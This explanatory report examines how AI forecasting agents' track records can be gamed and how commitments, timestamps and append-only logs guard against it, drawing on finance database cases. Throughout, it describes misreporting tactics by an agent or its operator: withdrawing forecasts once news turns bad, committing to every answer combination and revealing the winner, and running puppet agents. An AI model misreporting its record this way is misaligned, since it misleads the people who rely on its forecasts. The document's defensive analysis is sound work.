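# Withdrawn and Revised Predictions in the Track Records of AI Forecasting Agents

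## What a forecasting track record is and how it can be changed

A forecasting track record is the scored history of a forecaster's predictions. Meteorologists, bookmakers and members of online forecasting platforms have such records, which other people use to decide how far to trust the next prediction. AI forecasting agents now have them too. These agents are programs, usually built around a large language model, that search for news on a question and report a probability. Some do well enough that whether to trust them is a practical question. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup.

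All of this assumes that the record shows what the forecaster predicted at the time. If an agent can change, retract or hide a prediction before the outcome is known, its record can make it look skilled when it is not.

Baseball forecasts provide a record without that problem. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) compares win probabilities from FiveThirtyEight, an American statistics site, with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds for 25,165 major-league games between 2010 and 2019. Each forecast was made before its game, each game had a clear winner, and both sets of forecasts cover the same games. The betting odds did better on average. Most questions people ask AI agents are messier because they stay open for weeks or months, and the forecaster can act in the meantime.

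### The life of a forecast

Forecasting questions usually follow the sequence used on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people put probabilities on public questions. A question opens with written criteria for what will count as Yes and a closing date, after which it takes no more forecasts. The forecaster enters a probability, say 60%, which becomes the standing forecast and stays in force until the forecaster revises or withdraws it or the question closes. At resolution, the outcome is settled and the forecasts can be scored. Metaculus resolves a few questions as ambiguous or annuls them, because the facts remain unclear or an assumption behind the question proves false, and nobody gets a score on those questions.

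A forecast can stand for a long time and change along the way, so the scorer also needs a rule about time. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. The forecaster does nothing on day 1, enters 40% on day 2, moves to 70% on day 3, stays there on day 4, and goes to 80% on day 5. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, and their mean, +27, is the time-averaged score. Coverage, the share of the time the question is open during which the forecaster has a forecast standing, is 80%. The term can also apply to a set of questions, in which case an agent that forecast half of them has at most 50% coverage. A spot score ignores duration and counts only the forecast standing at one moment fixed in advance.

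Those numbers are meaningful only when compared with a reference forecast. Here the reference is a forecast of 50% on every question, which scores 0 by definition. It could also be the crowd's median forecast or a market price.

### Scoring one forecast

Most scoring in this field uses two formulas. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% on something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For the same 80% forecast, it is ln 0.8, or −0.22. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 0% scores minus infinity.

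Scoring conventions differ between papers. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so the original Brier score runs from 0 to 2, and a yes-or-no forecast gets twice the modern Brier score. Some statisticians also flip the sign of the log score so that lower is better.

Brier worried that forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather and end up "hedging" or "playing the system". The remedy is a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they state their true probability. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule strictly proper when only the true probability achieves that score. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper.

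A short calculation shows why. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance and considers stating some probability p. With chance 0.8 the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − p)²; with chance 0.2 it does not and the score is p². The expected score is

0.8 × (1 − p)² + 0.2 × p² = 0.16 + (p − 0.8)².

The forecaster cannot do anything about the 0.16, which is the price of real uncertainty. The other term is a penalty for moving away from 80% in either direction, and it vanishes only at p = 80%. The log score leads to the same answer, with a much harsher penalty near the extremes:

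| Stated probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.170 | −0.526 |
| 80% (the true belief) | 0.160 | −0.500 |
| 90% | 0.170 | −0.545 |
| 99% | 0.196 | −0.929 |

Some plausible scoring rules fail this test. If the score were simply the probability given to the correct outcome, our forecaster would expect 0.68 from reporting an honest 80% and 0.80 from claiming certainty. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster favored the correct outcome, has a related defect, because it gives 51% and 99% the same credit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) accepts accuracy as a sanity check on AI forecasters but never as the main measure.

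The calculation includes both outcomes because the forecaster is scored whether or not the event happens. If the forecaster can erase the forecast whenever the event fails to happen, the p² term disappears, and the remaining term, (1 − p)², is smallest at p = 100%. The best policy is then to claim to be certain that every event will happen, even though the scoring formula has not changed. Properness guarantees that honesty is the best policy for a single forecast that the forecaster cannot withdraw.

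The Brier score is also an average, so a short record can be badly misleading without any cheating. In the 2019 World Series, the Washington Nationals kept winning games they were expected to lose. The probabilities that Choe and Ramdas list give both FiveThirtyEight and the betting odds a score of about 0.30 over those seven games, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. If FiveThirtyEight had shown only Game 5, its score would have been 0.14.

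### Four ways to change a record

Revising a forecast means replacing it with a new one before the question resolves, while the old one stays on record. Forecasters usually revise in response to news, as good forecasters should. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models forecast 230 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket at a series of past dates, with search tools that returned only articles published by each date. The models' mean Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of a question's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without tools, it stayed near 0.769 throughout. The scores are high because most of these questions have more than two possible answers, and the score adds up the errors over all of them.

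An agent can use revision strategically to pass off a late forecast as an early one. An agent that forecast 80% for months and switched to 10% on the last day will look prescient if readers see only the final number. This works only if the old value is also deleted. In a well-known case from financial data, Enron in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998–2001. Paleka and colleagues note that many data repositories no longer carry the original values. Anyone testing a trading strategy on those repositories is using numbers that investors did not have at the time.

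Withdrawing means ending a forecast without replacing it. Metaculus has a button for this. In its example, a forecaster called Bailey holds 60% for three days of a five-day question and then withdraws. Bailey keeps the scores for those three days, gets zero for the other two, and ends with coverage of 0.6. A cross on the graph marks the withdrawal. Forecasts go stale, as Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* points out, so a forecaster who has stopped following a question can help readers by withdrawing an outdated forecast. But a forecaster can also withdraw because the news has turned against the forecast and a bad score is likely. How much that helps the forecaster depends on how withdrawals are scored.

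Deletion removes a forecast from the record, so readers cannot see that the forecaster ever made it. A forecaster might delete a duplicate or a typing error, or might want to leave a platform altogether. Metaculus, for example, removes a member's profile information and comments from its active database within five business days of a request. A forecaster might also delete a wrong forecast so that it doesn't count against them.

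The last act is publishing only some forecasts, which requires no tampering because the others never enter the public record. Metaculus lets members create private questions, partly for practice, and keeps the results out of their public scores. It is also reasonable for forecasters to specialize, such as an expert on elections who doesn't forecast earthquakes.

Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing which questions to answer, even when every forecast they publish is honest. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p), where p is below one half, should skip every question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p to protect that average. For example, an average of 0.16 corresponds to p = 20%. On a question with a 40% chance, even a forecaster who knows and states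 the exact probability expects a score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which would worsen the average. The forecaster therefore skips the kind of uncertain question on which other people most want help. A cruder method is to make private forecasts in both directions and publish only the one that came true.

Revision and withdrawal, as defined here, leave evidence that a reader can evaluate, either the old number or the cross on the graph. Deletion and partial publication leave no such evidence, so a reader who sees 500 forecasts cannot tell whether 1,000 were made.

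### A thousand questions and an agent that knows nothing

Suppose an agent faces 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of Yes when it opens. Halfway through, public news moves that chance to 90% on half of the questions and to 10% on the other half. The agent knows nothing about the questions and enters 80% on all of them.

Half of the questions resolve Yes, so the full record scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34. This is worse than the 0.25 the agent would have scored by always forecasting 50%, because its confidence had no basis. Suppose the agent then reads the news and withdraws the 500 forecasts that the news contradicts, and the record-keeper drops them.

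| Forecasts at 80% | Number | Resolve Yes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 0.34 |
| Kept: news moved the question to 90% | 500 | 450 (90%) | 0.10 |
| Withdrawn and dropped: news moved it to 10% | 500 | 50 (10%) | 0.58 |

The remaining record scores 0.10, and 90% of its forecasts come true. Someone who knew the coming news on the day the questions opened, and stated 90% on these 500 questions, would have scored 0.09. The ignorant agent therefore appears almost as good as one that knew the news in advance. It also appears slightly underconfident, because it said 80% about things that happened 90% of the time. Switching to the log score does not fix the problem, since the average still rises from −0.92 on the full record to −0.36 on what is left. Always saying 50% earns −0.69.

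Checking the surviving entries one by one would find nothing wrong, because each has its true date and original probability. Withdrawing the 500 forecasts produces the 0.10 only if they also disappear from the record. The agent could get the same result by deleting them outright, or by keeping all 1,000 private until the news came and then publishing the promising half with proof of their early dates.

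Following the standard advice to compare forecasters on the same questions only partly corrects for withdrawn predictions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because some situations are easier to predict than others. The agent's 0.10 on 500 questions therefore can't be compared directly with a rival's score on all 1,000. The agent still beats a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25 on the same 500 questions, but that comparison is misleading because the agent picked the questions after seeing the news.

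The example is deliberately extreme, and the trick yields less when the news is weaker. If the news moved questions only to 60% or 40%, the surviving forecasts would score 0.28, which is worse than answering 50% on every question. An agent that says 80% needs more than 65% of its surviving forecasts to come true before it looks skilled. If it said 60% instead, it would score 0.24, slightly better than answering 50% every time.

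### When the forecaster is an AI agent

A person patient enough to watch 1,000 questions could do all of this, but an AI agent can do it cheaply. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, a forecast from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5.85 when the model researched the question from scratch and $3.90 when it could reread its own notes from the previous date. At the lower price, updating forecasts on 1,000 questions would cost about $3,900. Checking only whether recent news has made an existing forecast look wrong should cost much less. The low cost also has an honest use, since an agent can keep its forecasts current in a way that few people would bother to.

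Running extra copies of an agent also costs almost nothing. Ye and colleagues ran each model four times on every question and date, and reported averages over all four runs. Separate runs of one model can follow different lines of research, so an operator who did the same in private could show only the best run. Copies can also be used to worsen the crowd's forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who opens many puppet accounts and has them make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered, which improves her score relative to the crowd. This is tedious to do by hand, but much less so for an operator who can launch another hundred agents from a script.

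A human track record belongs to one person who changes slowly, whereas an agent can keep its name while its underlying model changes. The leaderboard in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* has listed GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as separate entries, the first two twice, with and without a "High" setting. Separate entries are the careful choice, but an operator could instead merge a weak old version's record into a strong new one's, or retire a version with a bad record and start a new one. This problem is worse for questions that take a long time to resolve, because the version that made a forecast may no longer be in use by then.

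The operator of a forecasting agent usually holds its track record. On a public platform, someone else stores the forecasts and computes the scores, but a company that sells an agent often has the only complete log of its predictions and decides what outsiders see. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* acknowledges that readers may be skeptical of AI start-ups' claims about their own forecasting. Paleka and colleagues describe the gold standard for testing a forecaster as running it on unresolved questions, waiting for them to resolve, and then scoring the predictions. This can take months or years, during which the forecasts are held by whoever keeps the log.

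## Proving when a forecast was made

A company that holds the only log of its agent's forecasts can still prove that they existed before anyone knew the outcomes. It could publish each forecast immediately, but then a trading agent's competitors could see its forecasts before they trade, and a public forecast can change the behavior of the people it is about. A commitment avoids both problems by publicly binding the company to a forecast that it reveals later.

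### Committing to a forecast

Commitments rely on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) require that the hash be easy to compute and that nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same hash. Publishing the hash therefore commits the forecaster to the text without revealing it. In *Sealed Predictions*, George quotes an early example from the online forum LessWrong, where a user posted a 40-character hash of a prediction on January 28, 2011, and promised to write about the subject later.

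For a forecasting agent, the full procedure has six steps:

1. The agent writes out the forecast, including the exact question, the probability, the time, and its own name and version. For example: "Agent A, version 3. Will the European Central Bank cut rates by March 31? 70% Yes. December 1, 9:00 UTC."
2. It adds a long random number, the secret.
3. It computes the hash of the text and the secret together.
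4. It publishes the hash, or sends it to a timestamping service, and keeps the text and the secret private.
5. On a date fixed in advance, it publishes the text and the secret.
6. Anyone can now compute the hash again and compare it with the published one. If the two match, the agent has revealed the text it committed to.

The secret is necessary because forecasts are easy to guess. If the agent hashed only "70%", a rival could hash every whole percentage from 0% to 100% and see which of the 101 results matched. Adding the question and the date hardly helps, because the rival can guess those too. A 32-byte secret has about 10^77 possible values, which is far too many to try. To later claim that its 70% forecast was 30%, the agent would need another secret that produced the same hash, and the hash function makes finding one infeasible.

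Including the agent's name in the hashed text protects against copying. Without it, a rival could submit Agent A's published hash as its own, wait for Agent A to reveal its text and secret, and then reveal the same ones, which would match the hash. If the text begins with "Agent A", the rival can't pass the forecast off as its own.

### Who vouches for the time

A hash carries no date, so readers need evidence that it was published when the agent says it was. Many AI benchmarks rely on their own clocks. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from seven language models for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. Its software requested forecasts when each stage of the tournament opened, and again about 24 hours and 2 hours before kickoff. It stored the planned and actual time of each request, as well as errors, timeouts and invalid answers. Official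 results entered the database only after the forecasts. These precautions are useful, but the researchers control both the clock and the database. They hash the data only after the matches, so readers can detect changes made after the hashing but not before it.

In *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026) published forecasts for the last 56 World Cup matches in a public file on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They collected each forecast about 20 hours before kickoff, corrected formatting errors by hand, and uploaded it before the match began. They didn't need hashes because they weren't keeping the forecasts secret. Because the researchers write the dates in the file themselves, the independent evidence of timing is GitHub's record of the upload and any copies that outsiders made at the time.

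With a timestamping service, a third party supplies the date. Haber and Stornetta first consider a "digital safety-deposit box", a service that keeps a dated copy of every document. This exposes the documents to the service and takes a lot of storage, so they have the client send only a hash. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it, and doesn't need to keep a copy. This works well unless the service colludes with the client and signs a false date.

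One solution is to link the timestamps. Each certificate contains a sequence number, the time, the client's identity, the client's hash, and data from the previous certificate. To back-date a forecast to March, the timestamping service would have to insert it among the March certificates, but other clients already hold those. It can't post-date a forecast either, because the certificate would need data from requests that have not yet arrived. A skeptic can check the chain by asking the next client in the sequence for its certificate, then the one after that, and so on. The only fraud still possible is a fake chain longer than the skeptic is willing to check. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that a company called Surety has used this method since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the *New York Times*, so a forger would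 have to replace old newspapers in libraries.

Haber and Stornetta also propose a version with no central service, in which the hash determines which users must sign. If 90% of all users were corrupt and the rule required 500 signatures, a forger would have to try about 10^23 hashes before finding one that selected only corrupt signers. With an ordinary document, the forger also needs a plausible new text for each hash. If a forecast is hashed with a random secret, the forger can get a new hash by changing only the secret, so a forecasting platform should require many signatures.

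A public blockchain does a similar job with a ledger that thousands of computers copy and check. OpenTimestamps, a free tool that Todd developed, hashes the files' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains, which it records in the Bitcoin blockchain. A single Bitcoin transaction can date 10,000 files this way, and each file's owner keeps the short list of hashes that connects the file to the final one. A "calendar" server gives the user a provisional timestamp in about a second and should supply the full proof once Bitcoin has confirmed the transaction, usually within a few hours. The server cannot fake a proof, though it may fail to supply one.

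| Source of the time | What readers have to trust | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's own clock | The operator has not altered forecasts or dates | Seconds, if the operator is honest |
| Timestamping service | The service has not signed a false date | Seconds, if the service is honest |
| Linked timestamps | Other clients keep their certificates, and the service has not faked a long chain | Between the previous request and the next |
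| Bitcoin | No majority of the network's miners is falsifying the time | Two or three hours; almost certainly within a day |

Linked timestamps and blockchains both stop working if someone breaks the hash function, which is a concern for forecasts that take decades to resolve. The 2011 LessWrong prediction used SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Haber and Stornetta propose timestamping the old certificate again with a newer method before the old method fails.

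### When the timestamps are late

A timestamp error of two or three hours hardly matters on a question that stays open for months, but in the stock market it can make a good forecaster look useless. *Are Analysts' Recommendations Informative?* (Bradley, Clarke and colleagues, 2014) found this problem in I/B/E/S, a database of financial analysts' forecasts and recommendations where entries have also been altered and deleted.

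Earlier research using I/B/E/S had found that share prices barely moved when analysts upgraded or downgraded a stock during trading hours. Most of the movement seemed to come beforehand, so the researchers concluded that analysts were following the news. In the 2012 draft of their study, Bradley and colleagues checked 3,993 of these daytime recommendations from 2002–2007 against newswires. They could match only 13.55%, but 56% of the matches, or 305 recommendations, had appeared on a newswire earlier than I/B/E/S indicated. The average delay was 2.4 hours and the median was 1.3 hours. Correcting the times changed the average share price movement in the 30 minutes around a recommendation:

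| | I/B/E/S time | Newswire time |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | −0.07% | +1.83% |
| Downgrades | −0.09% | −2.10% |

I/B/E/S told the researchers that this happened because it used to rely more heavily on batches of recommendations from brokers, and it recorded when each batch arrived instead of when the analyst had published.

The 305 recommendations are less than 8% of those the researchers checked, and newswires may favor the ones that move prices. But many of the rest, though recorded as daytime recommendations, probably also came out earlier. On days with an upgrade that the researchers could not match, share prices had typically risen by about 0.8% before the market opened, and on days with an unmatched downgrade they had fallen by a similar amount.

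The delays may also distort comparisons between analysts. Bradley, Clarke and colleagues (2016), in *The Information Content of Analysts' Recommendations Revisited*, treat a daytime timestamp as a sign of delay because most of those they could check were late. By that measure, delays were more common for independent analysts and less common for analysts ranked as stars by *Institutional Investor* magazine. Ranking the two groups by how prices reacted would therefore have underrated the independents more.

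An AI agent can lose credit in the same way if someone compares its forecasts with market prices. Suppose it sees news early and moves to 80% while the market is still at 60%. If the timestamp is two hours late, the market may have reached 80% too, and the agent will seem to have copied it. A Bitcoin timestamp's margin of error is about as large as the average delay in I/B/E/S, so it is too coarse to show who moved first.

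### How to get a perfect score on ten events

Even a late timestamp correctly gives the latest time at which a forecast could have been made. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) states that a commitment shows that something existed in a particular form "at or before the commitment time". Haber and Stornetta similarly treat a timestamp as evidence only that a document has not been back-dated. A timestamp does not show what else the agent committed to.

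This allows a simple fraud. Ten yes-or-no events have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes. An agent can write an answer sheet for each combination, give each sheet its own secret, and timestamp all 1,024 hashes. After the events, it reveals only the sheet that got everything right. The date is genuine and the hash matches, and readers will be impressed because someone guessing at random would have had one chance in 1,024 of doing as well. Todd gives a smaller example, in which a person timestamps two conflicting chat logs and later produces whichever is more useful.

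The agent can avoid publishing all 1,024 hashes by combining them in the kind of tree that OpenTimestamps uses and publishing only the top hash. Later, it can reveal the winning sheet along with the ten hashes that connect it to the top. To prevent this, the rules must require the revealed text and secret to produce the published hash directly, with no tree in between.

An agent with some skill can do the same thing with much less work. If it is sure of seven of the events, it needs only eight sheets to cover the other three.

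The fix is to register three things before the first forecast: the agent, the list of questions, and the number of commitments it will make. Any commitment the agent doesn't reveal then counts as a failure. If it registers all 1,024 answer sheets and reveals only the perfect one, it has 1,023 failures. If it reveals all of them, exactly half its answers are wrong.

The penalty for not revealing a committed forecast has to be severe. Suppose an unrevealed forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. An agent that believes an event has an 80% chance can commit to 100%, reveal if the event happens, and stay silent if it does not. Its expected score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, much better than the 0.16 it would get by committing to 80% and always revealing. If an unrevealed forecast instead scores 1, the worst possible Brier score, the agent can't gain by hiding anything.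 Committing to 100% then has an expected score of 0.20, so the agent does best by committing to the 80% it believes.

But an honest agent that crashes or loses a secret gets the same penalty. On a record of 100 forecasts averaging 0.16, one lost secret adds about 0.008 to the average. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, expect a good agent to beat a busy prediction market by only 0.01 to 0.03, so two or three accidents could erase its advantage.

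George's web app avoids accidents by taking the decision to reveal a prediction away from the user. It stores each prediction in encrypted form, reveals it automatically on the chosen date, and doesn't let users delete it. If someone entered 1,024 answer sheets, the app would reveal all of them. However, users have to trust George, who could decrypt their predictions early.

An agent that answers customers' questions as they come in can't register a fixed list of them beforehand. It could instead register a rule, such as committing to every answer it gives and numbering the commitments in order. A gap in the numbers would then show that a commitment was missing.

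### Commit-and-reveal in AI forecasting projects

Foresight Arena applies much of this to AI agents. In each round, every registered agent forecasts the same set of about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. Each agent combines the round number, all its probabilities and a 32-byte secret into one hash, and submits the hash to the public blockchain Polygon before a deadline. The agent then has a limited time to reveal its forecasts. A program on the blockchain checks the revealed forecasts against the hash, reads the outcomes from the same system Polymarket uses, and computes the Brier scores. It also compares each agent's forecasts with Polymarket's prices at the commitment deadline.

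Revealing forecasts right after the deadline keeps them hidden just long enough to stop agents from reading each other's answers. As long as the reveal period ends before the events happen, an agent can't wait to see whether it was right before deciding whether to reveal its forecast.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that this produces a track record that "cannot be falsified or selectively reported". The claim about selective reporting is too strong. They describe no penalty for committing and then failing to reveal, so an agent that sees bad news during the reveal period could drop out of the round. Each agent is limited to one commitment per round, but anyone can register more agents. With seven questions, 128 agents could cover every possible set of answers, although keeping a perfect record through a second round would take 16,384. The hash formula also leaves out the agent's name, so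 a rival could copy another agent's commitment unless the program rejects duplicates.

Extra agents would be harder to create if people, and not just software, had to register. In Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026), each user could enter only one prize-eligible bot. Foresight Arena's open registration has the advantage that no organizer can keep an agent out. It is unclear how well its rules work in practice, because the leaderboard in the April 2026 paper is simulated and uses the names of real models as placeholders.

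MolTrust (2026), a Zurich-based service for AI agents that predict sports results, collects each agent's prediction, confidence and reasoning, and rejects predictions for matches that have already started. It hashes the whole submission, including the agent's identity, and writes the hash to Base, a public blockchain. After the match, it looks up the result and marks the prediction right or wrong. Because MolTrust already has the text, the agent can't avoid being marked wrong by refusing to reveal its prediction. Anyone can look up the agent's history.

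MolTrust's commitments are better at proving when a forecast was made than at keeping it secret. The service sees every prediction, and anyone with the hash can look up the full text. MolTrust also mentions no random secret in the hash, so a rival could test guesses against it, although the agent's free-text reasoning makes that harder. The rules do not include a fixed list of matches, so agents can choose to forecast only the easy ones.

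A forecast's text can be ambiguous even when its date is certain. MolTrust matches names approximately, with a similarity threshold of 0.55, so that it accepts "Man United" for "Manchester United". But "Manchester City" and "Manchester United" score 0.81 on one common measure of character similarity, so approximate matching could confuse the two teams.

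## Keeping every forecast in the record

A reliable date proves that a forecast existed by a certain time, but doesn't ensure that it stays in the record. The ignorant agent with 1,000 questions looked skilled because 500 of its forecasts had disappeared, even though the other 500 were all correctly dated. Readers therefore need a way to detect missing entries. Finance researchers have done this by comparing saved copies of a database with newer ones.

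### A database that changed between downloads

I/B/E/S, the database with the late timestamps, gives its subscribers the history of stock analysts' recommendations back to 1993. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven downloads of that history from 2000 to 2007, checking each against the next for the years both covered. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records had changed, depending on the pair, though none should have. The detailed counts below come from the paper's 2008 draft and differ slightly from the published ones.

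| Downloads compared | Records in the earlier one | Altered | Deleted | Added | Analyst's name removed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 and 2001 | 222,694 | 2,237 | 13,049 | 8,647 | 176 | 10.8% |
| 2001 and 2002 | 266,619 | 493 | 13,302 | 8,661 | 21 | 8.4% |
| 2002 and 2003 | 280,567 | 8,963 | 4,318 | 18,471 | 5,003 | 13.1% |
| 2003 and 2004 | 332,145 | 2,412 | 3,969 | 33,339 | 18,064 | 17.4% |
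| 2004 and 2005 | 450,225 | 1,589 | 92,244 | 3,208 | 538 | 21.7% |
| 2005 and 2007 | 414,881 | 131 | 4,535 | 1,892 | 36 | 1.6% |
| Total | | 15,825 | 131,417 | 74,218 | 23,838 | |

An alteration might turn a "buy" into a "hold". Removing an analyst's name leaves the recommendation in the database but takes it off that analyst's track record.

These changes made past success look like a better guide to future success than it was. The researchers ranked analysts by how well their recommendations had done over the previous six months, then measured how far the top fifth outperformed the bottom fifth over the next six. In a corrected version of the 2007 database, the gap was about 2.5 percentage points over the five days around a recommendation. It was 15% larger in the 2001 download, 20.5% in the 2002 download and 7.5% in the 2004 download. In the other three downloads, the gap did not differ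 significantly from that in the corrected version. Some skill persisted in every version, so the changes exaggerated a real effect.

The errors could also make analysts look worse. In the corrected data, share prices rose by an average of 3.02% over the three days around an upgrade, but in the 2004 download they rose by only 2.30%.

Thomson Financial, the company that sold the database, blamed most of the additions and deletions on a translation table, which converted each broker's own wording, such as "market perform", into a score from 1 to 5. When a broker changed its wording to "mkt. performer", for example, a clerk sometimes overwrote the old phrase instead of adding the new one. The software then couldn't translate the broker's old "market perform" recommendations, so they were all missing from the next download. In September 2001, one broker lost 1,716 recommendations this way. Thomson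 restored them in November 2002, apparently without telling subscribers, and didn't find the cause until 2007, when the researchers' questions prompted it to look.

Most of the other additions and deletions between 2003 and 2005 involved eight groups that produced recommendations by algorithm. Thomson said it had included them by mistake and later removed them. The names went missing in a botched cleanup of the table that matched analysts to stocks.

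Thomson attributed most of the alterations, by contrast, to requests from brokers. Many brokers had moved from a five-point scale to a simple buy, hold or sell, and some asked Thomson to convert their old recommendations too. Thomson estimated that about 20% of the alterations between 2002 and 2004 were its own mistakes in carrying out these requests. Converting the old scores makes a broker's history easier to read, but the database then shows recommendations that investors never saw.

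Ljungqvist and colleagues did not show that anyone changed the records to flatter an analyst, and they see little obvious reason for a vendor to falsify history. The affected recommendations were too optimistic in the first three downloads and too pessimistic in the next three, though it might look suspicious that bold recommendations, those far from the consensus, were more likely than others to need correction. An AI forecasting platform could make the same kind of mistake by merging two model names or renaming a category of questions.

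### Hedge funds that changed their past returns

Hedge funds had a clearer motive to change their records. These private investment funds voluntarily report monthly returns to commercial databases, which for years were one of the few ways they could advertise. Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield (2015), in *Change You Can Believe In?*, compared copies of these databases from 2007 to 2011, covering 12,128 funds. In a later summary, Patton reports that 5,446 of the funds, or 44.9%, had changed at least one past return by 0.01 percentage points or more. (The article's introduction gives the share as 49%.) About 21% had changed a monthly return by at least one percentage point, when the average monthly return was 0.62%.

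Some of these revisions are innocent. A fund that owns assets without a market price has to estimate their value, and it may have better information a month later. But 49.4% of the revisions changed returns that were more than a year old. Flipped signs, swapped digits and similar slips accounted for less than 2%.

On average, the revisions lowered funds' past returns, which is not what we would expect if funds were revising only to improve their records. A downward revision could still help a fund that had already used the higher numbers to attract investors. Patton and colleagues describe an anonymous fund that reported a double-digit gain in the last quarter of 2008, which put it in the top tenth of all funds. A few months later, it revised the gain to a large loss, and by mid-2009 it had closed.

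Fees may explain some of the downward revisions. Many funds have a high-water mark, so the manager earns a performance fee only on gains above the fund's previous peak. If a fund peaked at $110 a share and has fallen to $100, the manager must gain 10% before earning another fee. If the manager restates an old return so that the peak was only $104, a 4% gain is enough. Funds with a high-water mark revised their returns down by 0.62 percentage points on average, while funds without one revised theirs up by 0.40. The upward revisions are consistent with managers simply trying to make their records look better. The researchers could not observe why any manager made a change, so the fee explanation is their hypothesis.

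Whatever the reason for it, a revision predicted lower returns. The researchers sorted funds into those that had already revised a return and those that hadn't, using only information available to investors at the time, and followed both groups. The revisers earned about 0.3% a month less, or 3.6% a year. In their 2012 draft, the researchers had considered that funds willing to admit old mistakes might perform better.

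A critic in *Institutional Investor* argued that most of the changes were too small to matter and that investors expect preliminary figures to change slightly. That is a fair defense of a small correction made a month or two later, but it is less convincing for a change to a return from several years ago. It also does not explain why the revisers later did worse.

Investors who looked at only one copy of a database could not have known which funds had revised their records. Even people who save copies can miss entries that are added and deleted between copies. If an agent enters a forecast in February and deletes it in October, someone who downloads the record every January will never see it.

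### How a log exposes a missing entry

An append-only log lets its operator add entries but not remove or alter them without leaving evidence. In the simplest design, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If the operator removes forecast 400 from an agent's log, forecast 401 still contains the hash of forecast 400, which doesn't match the hash of forecast 399, now the entry before it.

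The operator can fix this by recalculating every hash from 401 onward, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The new chain is consistent but ends in a different hash, so the deletion is detectable only if someone outside the company kept a copy of the old final hash.

The best working model is Certificate Transparency, a system that protects web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate from a company called a certificate authority to prove that it is the real site. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong person, that person can pose as the bank. Public logs of certificates let the bank spot the false one. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *RFC 9162*, the system's technical specification, that the same method would work for any kind of data.

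These logs use the same kind of hash tree as OpenTimestamps, which makes checking much faster. Take a log with four forecasts:

1. The operator combines the hashes of the four forecasts into one top hash, K, signs it and publishes it with the number of entries, four.
2. Three more forecasts arrive. The operator combines them in the same way into another hash, L.
3. The operator hashes K and L together to get the new top hash, and publishes it with the number seven.
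4. To prove that the first four forecasts are still there, the operator sends L to anyone who kept K.
5. The reader hashes K and L together and compares the result with the new top hash.

If the operator had removed or changed one of the first four forecasts, the new top hash would no longer depend on K. The operator would then need to find a false L that made the reader's calculation produce the new top hash, and the hash function makes that infeasible.

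The proof stays short as the log grows. For a log with a million forecasts, it needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes at the usual 32 bytes per hash. A similar proof shows that a particular forecast is in the log. Readers can do both checks without downloading the other forecasts.

Somebody still has to download the whole record from time to time and check that the entries match the published hashes. In Certificate Transparency, independent monitors do this. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) reports that his monitor checked the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022 and calculated a top hash that did not match the one the log's operator had published. He traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, where a single bit in a hash had flipped, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

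The episode shows how sensitive the check is, and that a hardware fault can shut down a log. The operator could not repair Yeti 2022 because it had already signed the wrong top hash and could not find a certificate to match it, so the log had to stop accepting entries. Websites were unaffected because browsers already required certificates to have receipts from at least two logs. A forecasting agent should also use more than one log, so that one such fault doesn't end its track record.

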